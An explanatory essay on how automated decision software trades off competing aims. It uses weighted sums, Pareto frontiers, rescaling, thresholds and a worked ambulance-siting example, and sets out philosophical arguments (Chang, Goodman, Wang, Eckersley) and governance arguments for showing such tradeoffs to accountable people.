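# Value tradeoffs in automated decision systems: whether software should resolve them or show them to people

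## What a preference function is and where software holds one

Automated decision systems are programs that choose among options for an organisation, or rank them so that someone can choose. Delivery firms use them to match couriers with orders, hospitals to pick out patients for extra care, and public bodies to compare sites, routes and suppliers. Nearly all of these choices involve more than one aim, and the aims usually conflict. A faster service costs more, and a service that is fast on average may be slow for the people who live furthest away. A tradeoff means giving up some of one aim to get more of another. It is a value tradeoff when the right amount to give up depends on what somebody cares about as well as on the facts.

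Software that has to return a single answer needs a rule for trading one value against another, and people disagree about whether software should make that trade at all. Some argue that any such rule is a judgment open to dispute, so a program should show the tradeoff to people who can be held accountable for the decision. Others reply that an organisation is better off writing the rule down once and having a machine apply it consistently. More sceptical critics doubt that showing people a tradeoff gives them any real power over it. The argument depends on details of how these rules work.

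### From several aims to one answer

A preference function is a rule in software that ranks options by weighing several aims against each other. The most common kind is the weighted sum. An analyst measures every option on every aim, converts the measurements to a common scale, multiplies each score by a weight that sets how much that aim counts, and adds up the results for each option. The option with the highest total ranks first. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a handbook for British civil servants, gives the formula as V = (v1 × w1) + (v2 × w2) + …, where each v is an option's score on one aim, each w is that aim's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

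The conversion step puts different units, such as minutes and pounds, on a common scale so that they can be added. The usual method gives the worst option on each aim a score of 0, the best a score of 1 (or 100), and those in between proportional scores.

Suppose an ambulance service is choosing among three plans for where to put its stations. It cares about its mean response time over all calls and about its slowest rural responses, which it measures by the time within which it reaches nine in ten rural patients. The figures here are invented.

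| Plan | Mean response (min) | Slow-end rural response (min) | Score on mean | Score on rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 8.2 | 26 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 9.0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

Mean response times differ by 2.0 minutes between the best and worst plans. Plan B is 0.8 minutes faster than the worst, so it scores 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.4. Rural response times differ by 10 minutes, and plan B is 4 minutes faster than the worst, so it also scores 0.4 on that measure.

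If the weight on mean response is w, the weight on rural response is 1 − w, so plan A totals w and plan C totals 1 − w. Plan A has the higher total when w is above 0.5, plan C has the higher total when w is below 0.5, and they tie at exactly 0.5. A manager who changes the weight from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore moves the stations. Going from A to C adds 2 minutes to mean response and saves 10 at the rural slow end, so a weight of 0.5 treats one minute of mean response as worth five minutes at the rural slow end.

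Changing the weights also reverses the ranking of two options in a worked example from *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's manual on appraising public spending. The example scores four options on four criteria, and option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. If the weight on one criterion rises from 50% to 60%, with five percentage points taken from each of two others, C wins by 83 to 82.5. Under the guidance, analysts should test their own weights this way and take a close result back to the people who set the weights.

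A weighted sum is also compensatory, so a good score on one aim can make up for a bad score on another. Under the formula alone, enough speed in town can offset a wait of any length in the countryside.

### The Pareto frontier, resolving and surfacing

Software can rule out some options before anyone sets a weight. An option is Pareto-efficient when no other option is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-efficient options. Plans A, B and C are all on the frontier, because switching from any one of them to another shortens the wait on one measure and lengthens it on the other. A plan with a mean of 8.5 and a rural figure of 28 would not be on the frontier, because B has shorter waits on both measures. Rejecting that plan requires only the judgement that shorter waits are better, not a view on how to weigh town against country.

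Removing dominated options rarely leaves only one. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (van de Poll, 2026) models a college that could change six working practices, with hypothetical effects on staff absence, diploma completion and exit performance, and with cost as a fourth objective. The budget allowed 389 combinations, of which between 127 and 149, or about a third, were Pareto-efficient, depending on circumstances. To choose one, the model needed conversion rates. It counted a percentage point less absence as equal to a percentage point more diplomas, and valued either at 10,000 euros. Van de Poll writes that these rates are stated preferences and don't establish that the outcomes are economically equivalent.

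At this stage a system can resolve the tradeoff, by applying a preference function and returning one answer, or surface it, by showing what each option gains and gives up and leaving the choice to a person or body. Ambulance software could resolve the tradeoff by returning "plan C", or surface it by showing all three plans with their response times, perhaps with a note that choosing C over A cuts ten minutes from the slow end of rural response times but adds two minutes to the mean.

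One organisation can use the same software both to resolve tradeoffs and to show them to people. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a dispatch program at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway that assigns couriers to orders on a regular schedule. The program is meant to keep down total lateness at pickup, total lateness at delivery, and the total time couriers spend travelling to pickups. In live use, it resolves tradeoffs among these totals with weights or a strict order of priorities, which the company can set for each market in advance. Ceyhan then built a chat interface on a language model and ran it on past data to show people the tradeoffs. In one snapshot of 349 orders and 284 couriers, equal weights gave 166 minutes of delivery delay and 340 minutes of travel. Putting delivery delay first cut delivery delay to 144 minutes but raised travel to 381. Favouring shorter travel cut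 travel to 286 minutes but raised delivery delay to 368 and added 9 minutes of pickup delay. Tables of such runs help operations managers see what changing the weights would do, and help the company retune the live program.

So the tradeoff is visible to people in the back office but not on the street. Even in the back office, somebody has chosen which runs and which three measures go into the table. Whether any such menu (the set of options, measures and descriptions that a system shows a decision-maker) can be neutral is a separate dispute.

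### Compromises that no weights can reach

Plan B is Pareto-efficient and the obvious compromise, but the form of the rule excludes it whatever weight the ambulance service chooses, even if nobody there objects to it. B's total is 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w), which is 0.4 for every w, while the better of A and C always totals at least 0.5.

A weighted sum never selects B because a point halfway between A and C would have a mean of 8.0 minutes and a rural figure of 25, which beats B on both. No such plan exists, and the service can't build half of each, but using a weighted sum in effect compares B with that point. If the plans are plotted by their scores, choosing by weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler in from the top right corner, at an angle set by the weights, and stopping at the first plan it touches. B sits in a dent between A and C that the ruler can't reach at any angle. Optimisation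 researchers call efficient options in this position "unsupported".

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, gives two theorems on which options weighted sums can find. If every weight is above zero, the option that wins is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other option beats it outright. Conversely, every efficient option wins under some choice of weights if the set made up of the achievable outcomes and all outcomes worse than them is convex, which roughly means that it has no dents. If the set isn't convex, weighted sums may miss parts of the frontier. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) adds that weighted sums return only the extremes of a frontier that curves inward along its whole length, and it calls the method problematic for anyone who doesn't know the frontier's shape beforehand.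 One should expect dents when choosing from a short list of indivisible things, such as sites, suppliers or station plans.

Plan B is worse than the average of its rivals, so it deserves to lose if the service values every minute equally. But cutting the rural wait from 30 minutes to 26 could matter much more than cutting it by another six. Under the Government Analysis Function guide, analysts draw a curve for each criterion to capture such diminishing returns. If the curve gives 26 minutes a rural score of 0.7 instead of 0.4, Plan B wins at any weight between about 0.43 and 0.54. The failure to pick B therefore comes from using straight-line scores in a weighted sum, as the light-touch method in the Treasury supplement does.

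Other rules select B without a curve. One chooses the plan with the fastest mean response among those with a rural figure of 27 minutes or less. Another chooses the plan whose worst score is highest. Ceyhan describes formal rules related to both, and ParetoChat can use them where the underlying solver allows. Just Eat Takeaway's dispatch program accepts only weights and strict priorities, so a courier plan like B is likely to be missing from both the managers' tables and the live assignments, and managers could not tell from the tables that it was missing.

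### How rescaling moves the answer

Suppose the ambulance service sets weights of 0.45 for mean response time and 0.55 for rural response time. Plan C wins with a score of 0.55, against 0.45 for plan A. Then a consultant adds plan D, with a mean of 7.0 minutes and a rural time of 50. Plan A has the same mean and a rural time 20 minutes shorter, so there is no reason to choose D. But adding D raises the worst rural time from 30 minutes to 50, and the software rescales the rural scores over the new range.

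| Plan | Total before D | Rural score with D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| D | – | 0 | 0.45 |

Plan A now wins easily, and C drops to third. The weights and the forecasts for A, B and C have not changed.

The effect of a weight depends on the range it applies to. Before plan D was added, the rural weight of 0.55 was spread over a range of 10 minutes. Plan D widened that range to 30, so each rural minute now counts for a third of what it did. One minute of mean response time used to count as much as about 4 rural minutes and now counts as much as about 12. The choice between A and C switches when that number passes 5, so adding D reversed it.

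The effect is well documented. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, ranked eight suppliers on five criteria, then added a ninth that was worse than all eight on every criterion. Three pairs of the original suppliers changed places, though the top supplier stayed first. Removing suppliers one at a time caused reversals in three of eight cases. The scoring rule is more elaborate than a weighted sum, but the reversals come from an earlier step, the rescaling, which stretches or shrinks each criterion by a different factor when the list of suppliers changes. Edalatpanah also proves that the reversals cannot happen if the end points of each scale stay fixed when the list changes.

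Specialists have argued for decades over whether such reversals are errors. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces their systematic study to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding a dominated or nearly duplicate option could reorder the others under the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method built on pairwise comparisons. Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. Their reply has some force when the new option teaches people something. If the ambulance service had never imagined a 50-minute wait, plan D might make 30 minutes look tolerable, but in the example nobody reconsidered anything.

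*Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 combinations of method and data from the published literature. In 26 of them, the top option stayed on top when the losing options got worse. The strictest test splits the problem into pairs, ranks each pair and reassembles the list, and 13 of the 27 failed to reproduce their original ranking. The top option therefore looks fairly stable, but the order below it doesn't. However, the first test worsened the losing options only slightly, by amounts in line with the gaps between neighbouring options, so its result doesn't cover cases like Plan D, which tripled a range.

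One remedy practitioners use is to fix the scales in advance. The Government Analysis Function guide calls these global scales, as opposed to local scales, whose end points come from the options being compared. Global scales keep the answer from changing when options are added or removed, but someone still has to choose the end points. If the service had fixed its rural scale at 20 to 50 minutes from the start, plan A would have won even before anyone thought of plan D.

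The other remedy is swing weighting, in which the analyst asks people how much going from worst to best on one aim matters compared with going from worst to best on another. The Treasury supplement illustrates it with a family car. Safety matters a great deal to buyers, but it should get a low weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, because it does little to help buyers choose between them. By the same reasoning, the rural weight has to rise because plan D triples the range from worst to best on the rural aim. If the service's view of a minute hasn't changed, the weight rises to about 0.79 and C wins again. The remedy works as long as somebody asks the question again each time the range changes, which doesn't happen when software stores the weight as 0.55 and rescales every night.

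### Preferences outside the weights

Plenty of systems trade one aim against another without anything in them that looks like a weight.

The commonest case is a decision threshold, the predicted probability above which a system acts. Imagine software that listens to emergency calls, estimates the probability of cardiac arrest and sends an advanced crew when the estimate is high enough. It can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which wastes a crew, and a miss. If the probability is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and holding back has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper once p exceeds

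cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The standard reference for this formula is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss is as bad as four false alarms, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. If 100 calls each have a probability of exactly 0.2, sending a crew to all of them produces 80 false alarms, and sending none produces 20 misses, which are as bad as 80 false alarms. In this simple form, the formula assumes that correct decisions carry no penalty and that the probabilities are accurate.

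The formula can also be used to work out how bad one error must be relative to the other to justify a given threshold. A threshold of 0.5, the default in many programs, implies that the two errors are equally bad. A threshold of 0.9 implies that one false alarm is as bad as nine misses. In a credit-scoring example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, lending to a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one. By the formula, a lender with those costs should refuse anyone whose chance of being a bad borrower is above one in six. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), a paper that grew out of a US national security commission, counts setting thresholds among the value judgments in building a system, along with choosing the weights in an objective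 and deciding which factors to include.

Software can also hold a preference function in its hard constraints, which are limits an option must meet to be considered. No gain elsewhere can make up for missing a limit, and improving on it further earns no credit. Suppose the ambulance service asks for the fastest mean response subject to a maximum rural figure. A maximum of 30 minutes gives plan A, anything from 26 up to just under 30 gives B, and anything from 20 up to just under 26 gives C. The limit settles the choice as completely as a weight would, though it may look like a technical requirement. A limit can also be the honest way to express a commitment that nobody means to trade, and Horvitz and colleagues recommend logical limits where policy rules out an outcome.

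The choice of what to predict can also introduce a preference. A US health-care system from Optum scored patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost. Cost is a poor measure of illness when different amounts have been spent on equally sick people. Horvitz and colleagues note that the system processed millions of patients and had a substantial disparate impact on Black patients compared with white patients. Adjusting a threshold afterwards would have changed how many people got help, but not how they were ranked. In the extreme case, an aim that nobody measures gets no weight at all.

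Last, a system may learn its preferences. In reinforcement learning, developers give a program a numerical reward for what it does, and training adjusts the program to collect more of it. If the reward for a driving program combines points for speed with penalties for near misses, the ratio between them is a weight, and it is in the training code, where people who later use the product don't see it. Sometimes the reward is itself estimated from records of human choices, so nobody wrote the ratio down. Language models also acquire preferences in training. Ceyhan plans a similar approach for couriers, using logs of managers' sessions with the chat interface, including their requests and the solutions they saved, to build a model of what the managers prefer. The live dispatch program would then apply that model without asking them again.

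## The case for surfacing: setting the weights is a value judgment

The choice between ambulance plans A and C depended on how many minutes at the rural slow end are worth one minute of mean response. Supporters of surfacing object to leaving that number to whoever writes the software. Some would be satisfied if people with the proper authority set it openly. Others think that in many cases there is no right number.

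### What supporters ask for

Cambridge researchers Rune Nyrup, Jess Whittlestone and Stephen Cave wrote *Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated* in 2019 for Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life, which was reviewing AI in public services. The paper appears in the volume of written evidence for the committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*. Their rule for public servants is that no AI system should make, or contribute substantially to, a decision that relies on a potentially controversial value judgement unless people oversee it. They also say that every value judgement behind the system's decisions should be explicit, and that the relevant decision-makers should approve those judgements as far as possible.

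They define a value judgement as a practical judgement about the ethical worth of a course of action, including which ends to pursue, which means are acceptable and how to balance competing considerations. A hospital might want the best overall health outcomes its budget can buy. Withdrawing care from patients who are unlikely to recover might achieve that but would be unacceptable, and the hospital still has to prioritise somehow. Software that simply maximises outcomes settles the matter by default, because nobody has specified which actions are ruled out. In their policing example, a system that sends officers wherever they will make the most arrests leading to successful prosecutions may favour street crime over fraud, which is harder to detect and prosecute. The system outputs only a list of places to patrol, which doesn't show that fraud has been given lower priority.

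The paper's title is stricter than its proposal. Nyrup and colleagues accept that public bodies will automate some decisions, but want them to disclose what the system optimises, what limits it works within and what tradeoffs it makes, including how well it performs for different groups. They add that explaining the system's inner workings becomes irrelevant once people have stated the values openly and checked that the system follows them. The checking matters a lot, because few people would have disputed the stated aim of Optum's patient-scoring software, which was flawed because it predicted the wrong thing.

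Other supporters distinguish between software that acts as an optimiser and software that acts as a mediator. An optimiser finds the best way to reach a stated goal, which suits route planning or fraud detection. A mediator shows people where their aims conflict and how much pursuing each would set back the others, without recommending anything. On this view, housing and energy policy need a mediator because the dispute is over whose priorities should count.

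The same demand applies to decision thresholds. A police force can try to catch as many high-risk offenders as possible and accept more false alarms, or it can try to sort people correctly overall. In separate evidence to the Committee on Standards in Public Life, the law lecturer Jamie Grace asked policymakers to be open about which kind of accuracy they had chosen for a risk tool.

### Why the weights need a mandate

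The ambulance plans illustrate the reasoning behind these demands. Plan A is faster on average, but plan C is faster for the rural patients who wait longest. A planner who counts every minute equally, whoever is waiting, may prefer A, while one who thinks the service owes everyone a tolerable wait may prefer C. Both views are reasonable, and neither planner has the facts wrong.

Part of the planners' disagreement might be factual, and better data would narrow that part. If clinicians could say how survival falls with each minute of delay, the service could compare expected deaths instead of minutes. But if plan A then saved slightly more lives in total while plan C spread the risk more evenly, the planners would still disagree about how many lives an even spread is worth, and measuring response times would not settle that. A survey would show what residents think, but somebody would have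 to decide whether to average the answers and whether to give more weight to the people with the longest waits.

Residents will disagree, partly because of where they live. Nyrup and colleagues treat such disagreement as normal in public ethics. Voting, consultation and the courts exist partly to produce judgements that people can accept as a basis for acting together, even when they would have chosen differently. Public officials belong to those institutions or carry out their decisions. An engineer who types in a weight of 0.55 makes the same kind of judgement, though no one has asked them to.

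Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It wrongly classed black defendants as high risk twice as often as it did white defendants. Because re-arrest rates differed between the groups, no tool could have equalised those errors while also making a given score mean the same risk for every group. Either choice is defensible. They thought the deeper fault was that nobody had made the choice explicit before investigative journalists audited the data.

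These points show that somebody with authority should approve the weights, but not that software shouldn't hold them. If an elected board debates the weight and votes for 0.55, it has answered every point above, and the program can apply that number from then on. The argument also has less force against a private firm. Just Eat Takeaway may decide, within the law, how to trade late dinners against couriers' travel time, though the couriers might disagree. Supporters of surfacing need a claim about the options themselves to show that something goes wrong even when the right people have set the weights.

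### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Numbers cannot be related this way, because two numbers are equal if neither is larger. The usual argument that options can be incommensurable is the small improvement test.

Suppose a board member knows all the figures for plans A and C, has thought about them, and finds neither better. The planners then improve A slightly, producing a plan A+ with a mean of 6.9 minutes instead of 7.0 and the same rural figure. A+ is clearly better than A. If A and C had been equally good, A+ would also be better than C, and a six-second improvement would determine the location of every station in the county. But most people who were torn between A and C would still be torn between A+ and C, so A and C were not equally good.

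In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) applies the same test to a career choice. Someone torn between accountancy and music learns that the accounting job pays another $500 a year. The accounting job already paid more, so the extra $500 need not change anything.

No scoring rule can reproduce this pattern. If software gives each plan a number, the closest it can come to showing that neither A nor C is better is to give them the same number. For the same reason, it must give A+ the same number as C. A and A+ then have equal scores, although A+ is plainly better. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.5, for example, ties A with C, but even a slight improvement to A breaks the tie, so A+ scores higher than C.

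A range of acceptable exchange rates would produce the pattern. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, borrows this idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who call two options incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. Suppose a minute of mean response time can reasonably be valued at anywhere from 3 to 8 rural minutes. Plan C wins at rates below 5, and plan A wins at rates above 5. Plan A+ lowers the crossing point only to about 4.8, so people can still reasonably prefer either plan. Plan A would need a mean below about 5.7 minutes to win at every rate in the range.

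On this view, choices are hard only within a certain range, and outside it one plan is simply better. *The Specification Trap (2025)* draws a more sweeping conclusion from Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. It calls weighting and adding them an arbitrary suppression of the conflict, since there is no right weighting to discover. But Wang points out that incommensurability is a relation between options, and that two values can differ in kind while the choice between particular options stays easy. Speed and fairness are different things, for example, but nobody would refuse to add one second to the mean wait to take ten minutes off the worst rural waits.

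### Chang and Goodman on commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang has done the most to bring this idea to the design of AI. She says the options in a hard choice are "on a par". They differ in kind and neither is better, but they are in the same neighbourhood of value, so people can still compare them. Her usual examples are career choices, but she wrote in the New Statesman (2021) that government policies can also be on a par. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, she thinks the mistake in current AI is the assumption that two options must be equal if neither is better.

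In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang rejects the idea that software can pick at random whenever no option is best. She thinks a coin toss is acceptable when the chooser is uncertain, when the options can't be compared at all, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open. Between options on a par, she thinks it is never "intrinsically" permissible, meaning that nothing in how the options relate to each other justifies it. Outside reasons, such as saving time, could still justify it, so a dispatcher with two seconds to act could presumably toss the coin.

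Chang argues that people should commit instead. In a February 2025 talk, reported in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she distinguished committing from drifting. Someone who commits to a life with Harry puts themselves behind that choice, which gives them a new reason to prefer him. Someone who drifts into living with Harry makes the same choice without gaining that reason. A machine could predict which way someone would commit, but a prediction is not a commitment, and a system that acted on it would diverge from the person's values. Chang also said that developers now handle tradeoffs by assigning weights, sampling the results and adjusting the weights until the results look acceptable. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, she proposed to remedy this by teaching models to recognise hard choices and hand them to people, which she admitted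 would be expensive.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses her theory to argue that machines cannot make some choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that combines everything good and bad about a result into one number. Options on a par can't be scored this way, so AI cannot resolve a choice between them, however capable it becomes. Goodman's test case is fairness in hiring software. He cites a survey that found more than twenty-one definitions of algorithmic fairness, along with a proof that three common conditions for fair scoring generally can't all be met at once, even approximately. He concludes that picking a definition is a hard choice, and that only people can commit to one.

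The conclusion doesn't follow from the proof, which shows that the conditions conflict but not that none is better than another for a given job. A hospital might have good reason to insist that a risk score mean the same thing for every patient, and a court might have good reason to care more about who is wrongly detained. Each could then face a conflict between definitions without facing a hard choice in Goodman's sense.

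Chang's theory is also harder to apply to organisations than to individuals. Someone who chooses music over accountancy lives with the result, but when an ambulance board commits to plan A, rural patients live with it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) address this problem in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They apply Chang's theory without claiming that it is better than its rivals, and treat hard choices in system design as political because the people affected have conflicting interests. They argue that developers and those who govern a system have a duty to mediate such choices, and should give people ways to dissent before, during and after the decision.

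Their case is Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs and got false matches, 40% of which were of people of colour. Amazon replied that the group had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommends for such a serious use. Both sides wanted a safe system, but Dobbe and colleagues see two standards of safety in the exchange. One fits Amazon's agreements with its customers, and the other fits what the public may expect from the police. Amazon's engineers couldn't settle which standard applied by committing to one, because a public commitment needs a mandate. The argument from hard choices therefore depends on the more modest argument.

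### Why an optimiser cannot see a hard choice

Chang and Goodman say that machines leave no room for hard choices. In a paper presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang tries to show exactly where the machines' design goes wrong. Wang calls this flaw the Identification Problem.

Software that uses a weighted sum can never identify a choice as hard, for the reason already given. Software that stops at the Pareto frontier lists both A and C without ranking them, but it does the same with easy choices. Suppose another plan has a mean of 7.1 minutes and a rural figure of 20. Compared with plan A, it is six seconds slower on the mean and ten minutes faster at the rural slow end. Neither plan beats the other on both measures, yet hardly anyone would hesitate to choose between them. The frontier also contains options that people regard as exactly equal. Listing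 every efficient option therefore doesn't show people whether a choice is hard, and they have to work that out for themselves.

Measures of a model's own uncertainty don't help either, because a model that splits its probability evenly between two actions may lack information or may rate the two equally.

Wang derives three problems for anyone trying to align such systems with human values.

The *blockage* problem is that work stalls when somebody has to supply the weights. A panel of ethicists might agree, with complete confidence, that efficiency and fairness both matter and that no exact ratio between them is correct. The program would still need a ratio, and the panel couldn't find one by averaging their views or reducing their doubts, because they already agree and are certain. Only a few moral theories avoid this problem, such as pure utilitarianism or a strict order of priorities.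 Unlike the mandate argument, the problem applies even to weights that everybody has approved.

The *untrustworthiness* problem starts from Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who needed him. If the student had found the choice easy, people would think something was wrong with him, and Wang expects them to have similar doubts about a machine that never finds a choice hard. This seems the weakest of the three problems. People trust plenty of devices that show no difficulty in deciding, and suspicion of a machine is poor evidence that its decisions are bad.

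The *unreliability* problem affects systems that learn from people's choices, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon all along, come to prefer it after thinking about it, or found neither better and picked one arbitrarily. The record of the choice is the same in each case. Ceyhan wants to use managers' saved solutions to model what Just Eat Takeaway's managers prefer, and those solutions would have the same problem. Some will reflect a settled view about couriers' travel time, and others will be options a busy manager picked without much thought.

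Wang thinks the Identification Problem may have a technical answer, perhaps running many acceptable sets of weights and flagging the cases where their results differ. The Resolution Problem would remain. Wang uses "resolving" a hard choice to mean forming a preference through deliberation where there was none before, as the student might by deciding what sort of man to be. A machine can always pick an option, but no known system revises its own objectives as freely as people revise theirs. Wang is unsure that anyone should build one that could, because its aims would be harder to track and might drift from human ones. Wang also doesn't want people to take over every hard choice, since some decisions must be made too quickly for that.

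Language models fit this account less neatly. A model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona will readily say that the choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that the model is advising or playing a part, and has no stake in the holiday. That may be true, but a system whose job is to surface tradeoffs only has to flag the right cases, which it can do without a stake. Wang accepts that a model could in theory be trained to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but doubts that this would work in practice, because few people can tell incommensurability from indifference or doubt, and a panel of experts who could would not be representative. These are real obstacles to collecting the data, but they are far from proof that it can't be done.

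### Wang against Chang and Goodman

Although the three broadly agree about current machines, Wang thinks Chang and Goodman argue badly for their conclusion. Chang doesn't say which technology she means, and a chatbot that discusses careers is very different from a program that steers a car. Goodman is more technical but covers only two kinds of machine learning, and wrote before ChatGPT came out. Neither explains what goes wrong when a machine fails to notice a hard choice, which the three problems above are meant to explain.

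Wang also objects to defining hard choices by the reasons a chooser has. On Chang's account, a choice is hard when the reasons run out and the chooser has to create new ones. Wang holds that no existing program responds to reasons, so testing programs against that definition is unproductive. Wang also sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin for the holiday, while Chang would still see some fault in it.

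Another complaint, that Goodman and Chang offer nothing constructive, is fairer of Goodman than of Chang. Chang proposes that machines stop at hard choices and wait for human input, but she gives little engineering detail on how a machine would recognize a hard choice, which Wang shows is difficult.

### When sound principles form a circle

Eckersley reaches a similar conclusion mathematically in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. Philosophers who study how to compare populations of different sizes have proved that certain attractive principles cannot all hold at once. Gustaf Arrhenius, for example, proved that any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. The best known is that some enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy.

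These proofs show that the principles together require a circular ranking. One principle requires the second population to be at least as good as the first, another requires the third to be at least as good as the second, and so on, until a final principle requires the first population to be better than the last. No ranking can satisfy all the principles, so no formula that scores every outcome can either, because the scores would rank the outcomes.

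Eckersley argues that learning the formula from human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the people giving feedback hold the same conflicting principles. Setting an exchange rate between total and average wellbeing doesn't solve it either, because a rate that seems sensible today lets one far outweigh the other once the population grows. A designer could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do, but Eckersley thinks it irresponsible to build one into a high-stakes system without political consensus on which one to accept.

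The remaining option is for the system to leave some pairs unranked. At least two comparisons in the circle must stay open, because if only one does, the others together determine its answer. Eckersley also works out a version with probabilities. Any single ranking must contradict at least one comparison in the circle, so the probabilities of contradicting each one must add up to at least 1. In a circle of four comparisons, at least one principle therefore has a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

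The theorems from population ethics concern who will exist, which the ambulance service isn't deciding. Ranking options by a weighted sum of response times also can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Eckersley conjectures that similar results hold wherever aims compete, and points to the proofs about fairness. The theorems are strong evidence against putting a complete ranking into software that plans for future populations, but much weaker evidence against putting one into courier dispatch software.

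### Three objections

The choice between mean and rural minutes may be hard only because nobody has found the correct rate between them. The small improvement test cannot rule this out. Someone who doesn't know which of two sealed envelopes holds more money won't be swayed by an extra pound in one of them, even though one may well hold more. Chang's reply, which Goodman sets out, uses a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet where all that matters is which tastes better to the person eating. The diner has tried both and is the final authority on their own taste, so they aren't missing any information. They may still find neither better, even if whipped cream is added to the pie.

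The reply is fairly persuasive about dessert, but no one is the final authority on what a rural minute is worth. Like most philosophers in the field, Wang thinks the hardness lies in the values, but doesn't argue for this view. The dispute may matter less to the ambulance board than it seems. If a correct rate exists and nobody knows it, the engineer who wrote 0.55 doesn't know it either, and the case for telling the board remains. But ignorance calls for a different response, because more thought or research might resolve it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning (2025)* explores whether people who refine their understanding of what they value can find an option that is better on every count, so that they need no weights.

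*Every choice implies an exchange rate.* The service must put its stations somewhere. If it chooses C over A, it acts as though a minute of mean response is worth no more than 5 rural minutes, even if its members say the two can't be compared. If the service declines to write the rate down, it still applies one, but the rate is hidden.

The arithmetic is right, but it gives a limit, not a rate, and it assumes that the choice expressed a preference. Economists who infer preferences from choices generally assume that people can rank every pair of options, so their method can't prove that people do. Goodman cites psychological research suggesting that people often form preferences as they choose, and give different answers when the question is asked in a different form. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), people forced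 to choose between incomparable options may silently weigh their aims differently on different occasions, and so seem to contradict themselves.

Still, the objection has some force. A board that refuses to state a rate may favour the countryside in March and the town in June, and the patients who lose out in each case have a reasonable complaint. Incommensurability explains how that can happen without anyone being irrational, but it doesn't make the result fair.

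Wang raises the objection that it is a double standard to condemn AI for failing to recognise hard choices. Older programs have made decisions for people for decades without recognising them, and people seem content. Wang grants that the blockage problem is just as real for traditional programs, but says that AI makes it more pressing because AI systems are more general and work with less supervision.

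Eckersley avoids the double standard by applying the argument to everyone, including rigid bureaucracies that use no AI. The theorems apply equally to the quality-adjusted life years that Britain's health service uses and to the monetary value that the American environmental regulator assigns to a statistical life. But accepting the argument then means condemning much of ordinary public administration, which some readers will take as a reason to doubt it.

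The premise that people were content is also doubtful. Defendants scored by COMPAS could hardly object to a tradeoff nobody had told them about, and the objections came once journalists found it.

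## How a preference function in software escapes governance

An ambulance board that debates the rural weight and votes for 0.55 has authorized that number, but the board may never vote if a supplier sells the service a planning program with the weight already set. The purchasing department checks the price and delivery date, and the planners read the program's ranking as a factual finding about stations. A few years later, there may be nobody at the service who knows that the ranking depends on a choice about how to weigh rural areas against towns.

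Supporters of showing tradeoffs to people think this happens often, and it gives them an argument that doesn't depend on the options being incommensurable. Even if there were a correct rate for trading rural minutes against mean minutes, nobody at the service could check whether the program used it.

### Policy bought as equipment

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that American public bodies have a "procurement mindset", in which they buy machine-learning systems much as they buy other goods. The rules on public purchasing protect things like price, fair bidding and competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. A federal agency must normally publish a proposed regulation and take comments on it, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts and agency management. A preference function bought under a contract therefore skips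 the stage at which outsiders could object to it.

The IRS, the American tax authority, has openly described its predictive modelling as internal enforcement policy that it could develop without public feedback. The IRS's Taxpayer Advocate wanted guidance inside software to get the same vetting as written instructions to staff, but failed to get it. An instruction can therefore avoid that vetting if it is built into software.

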